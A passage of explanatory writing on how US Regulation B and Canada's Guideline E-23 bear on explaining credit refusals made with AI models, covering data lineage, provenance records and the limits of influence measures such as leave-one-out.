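Regulation B sets a more specific rule for American lenders. They must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and "you didn't reach the required score" doesn't count as one. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

Lineage would show which factors the instalment agent's model received, so the shop could avoid naming any others. To choose the four that mattered most, the shop would also need a measure of influence, and different methods can select different factors. Leave-one-out, for instance, could miss an unpaid bill that appears in two credit reports, because removing either report leaves the bill in the other.

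The commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may give just "length of residence" as the reason, even if the applicant can't tell whether the period was too short or the lender had the wrong address. An American notice can therefore comply with the regulation and still be less useful to the applicant than one sentence about where the address came from.

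Canada's Guideline E-23 covers how banks choose, test and monitor their models, including AI models. Provenance records could help a bank show its supervisor where a model's data came from. The bank would also have to show that the model suits its purpose, which it can't do from the lineage of individual decisions. The guideline doesn't give customers a right to an explanation when a bank refuses them.
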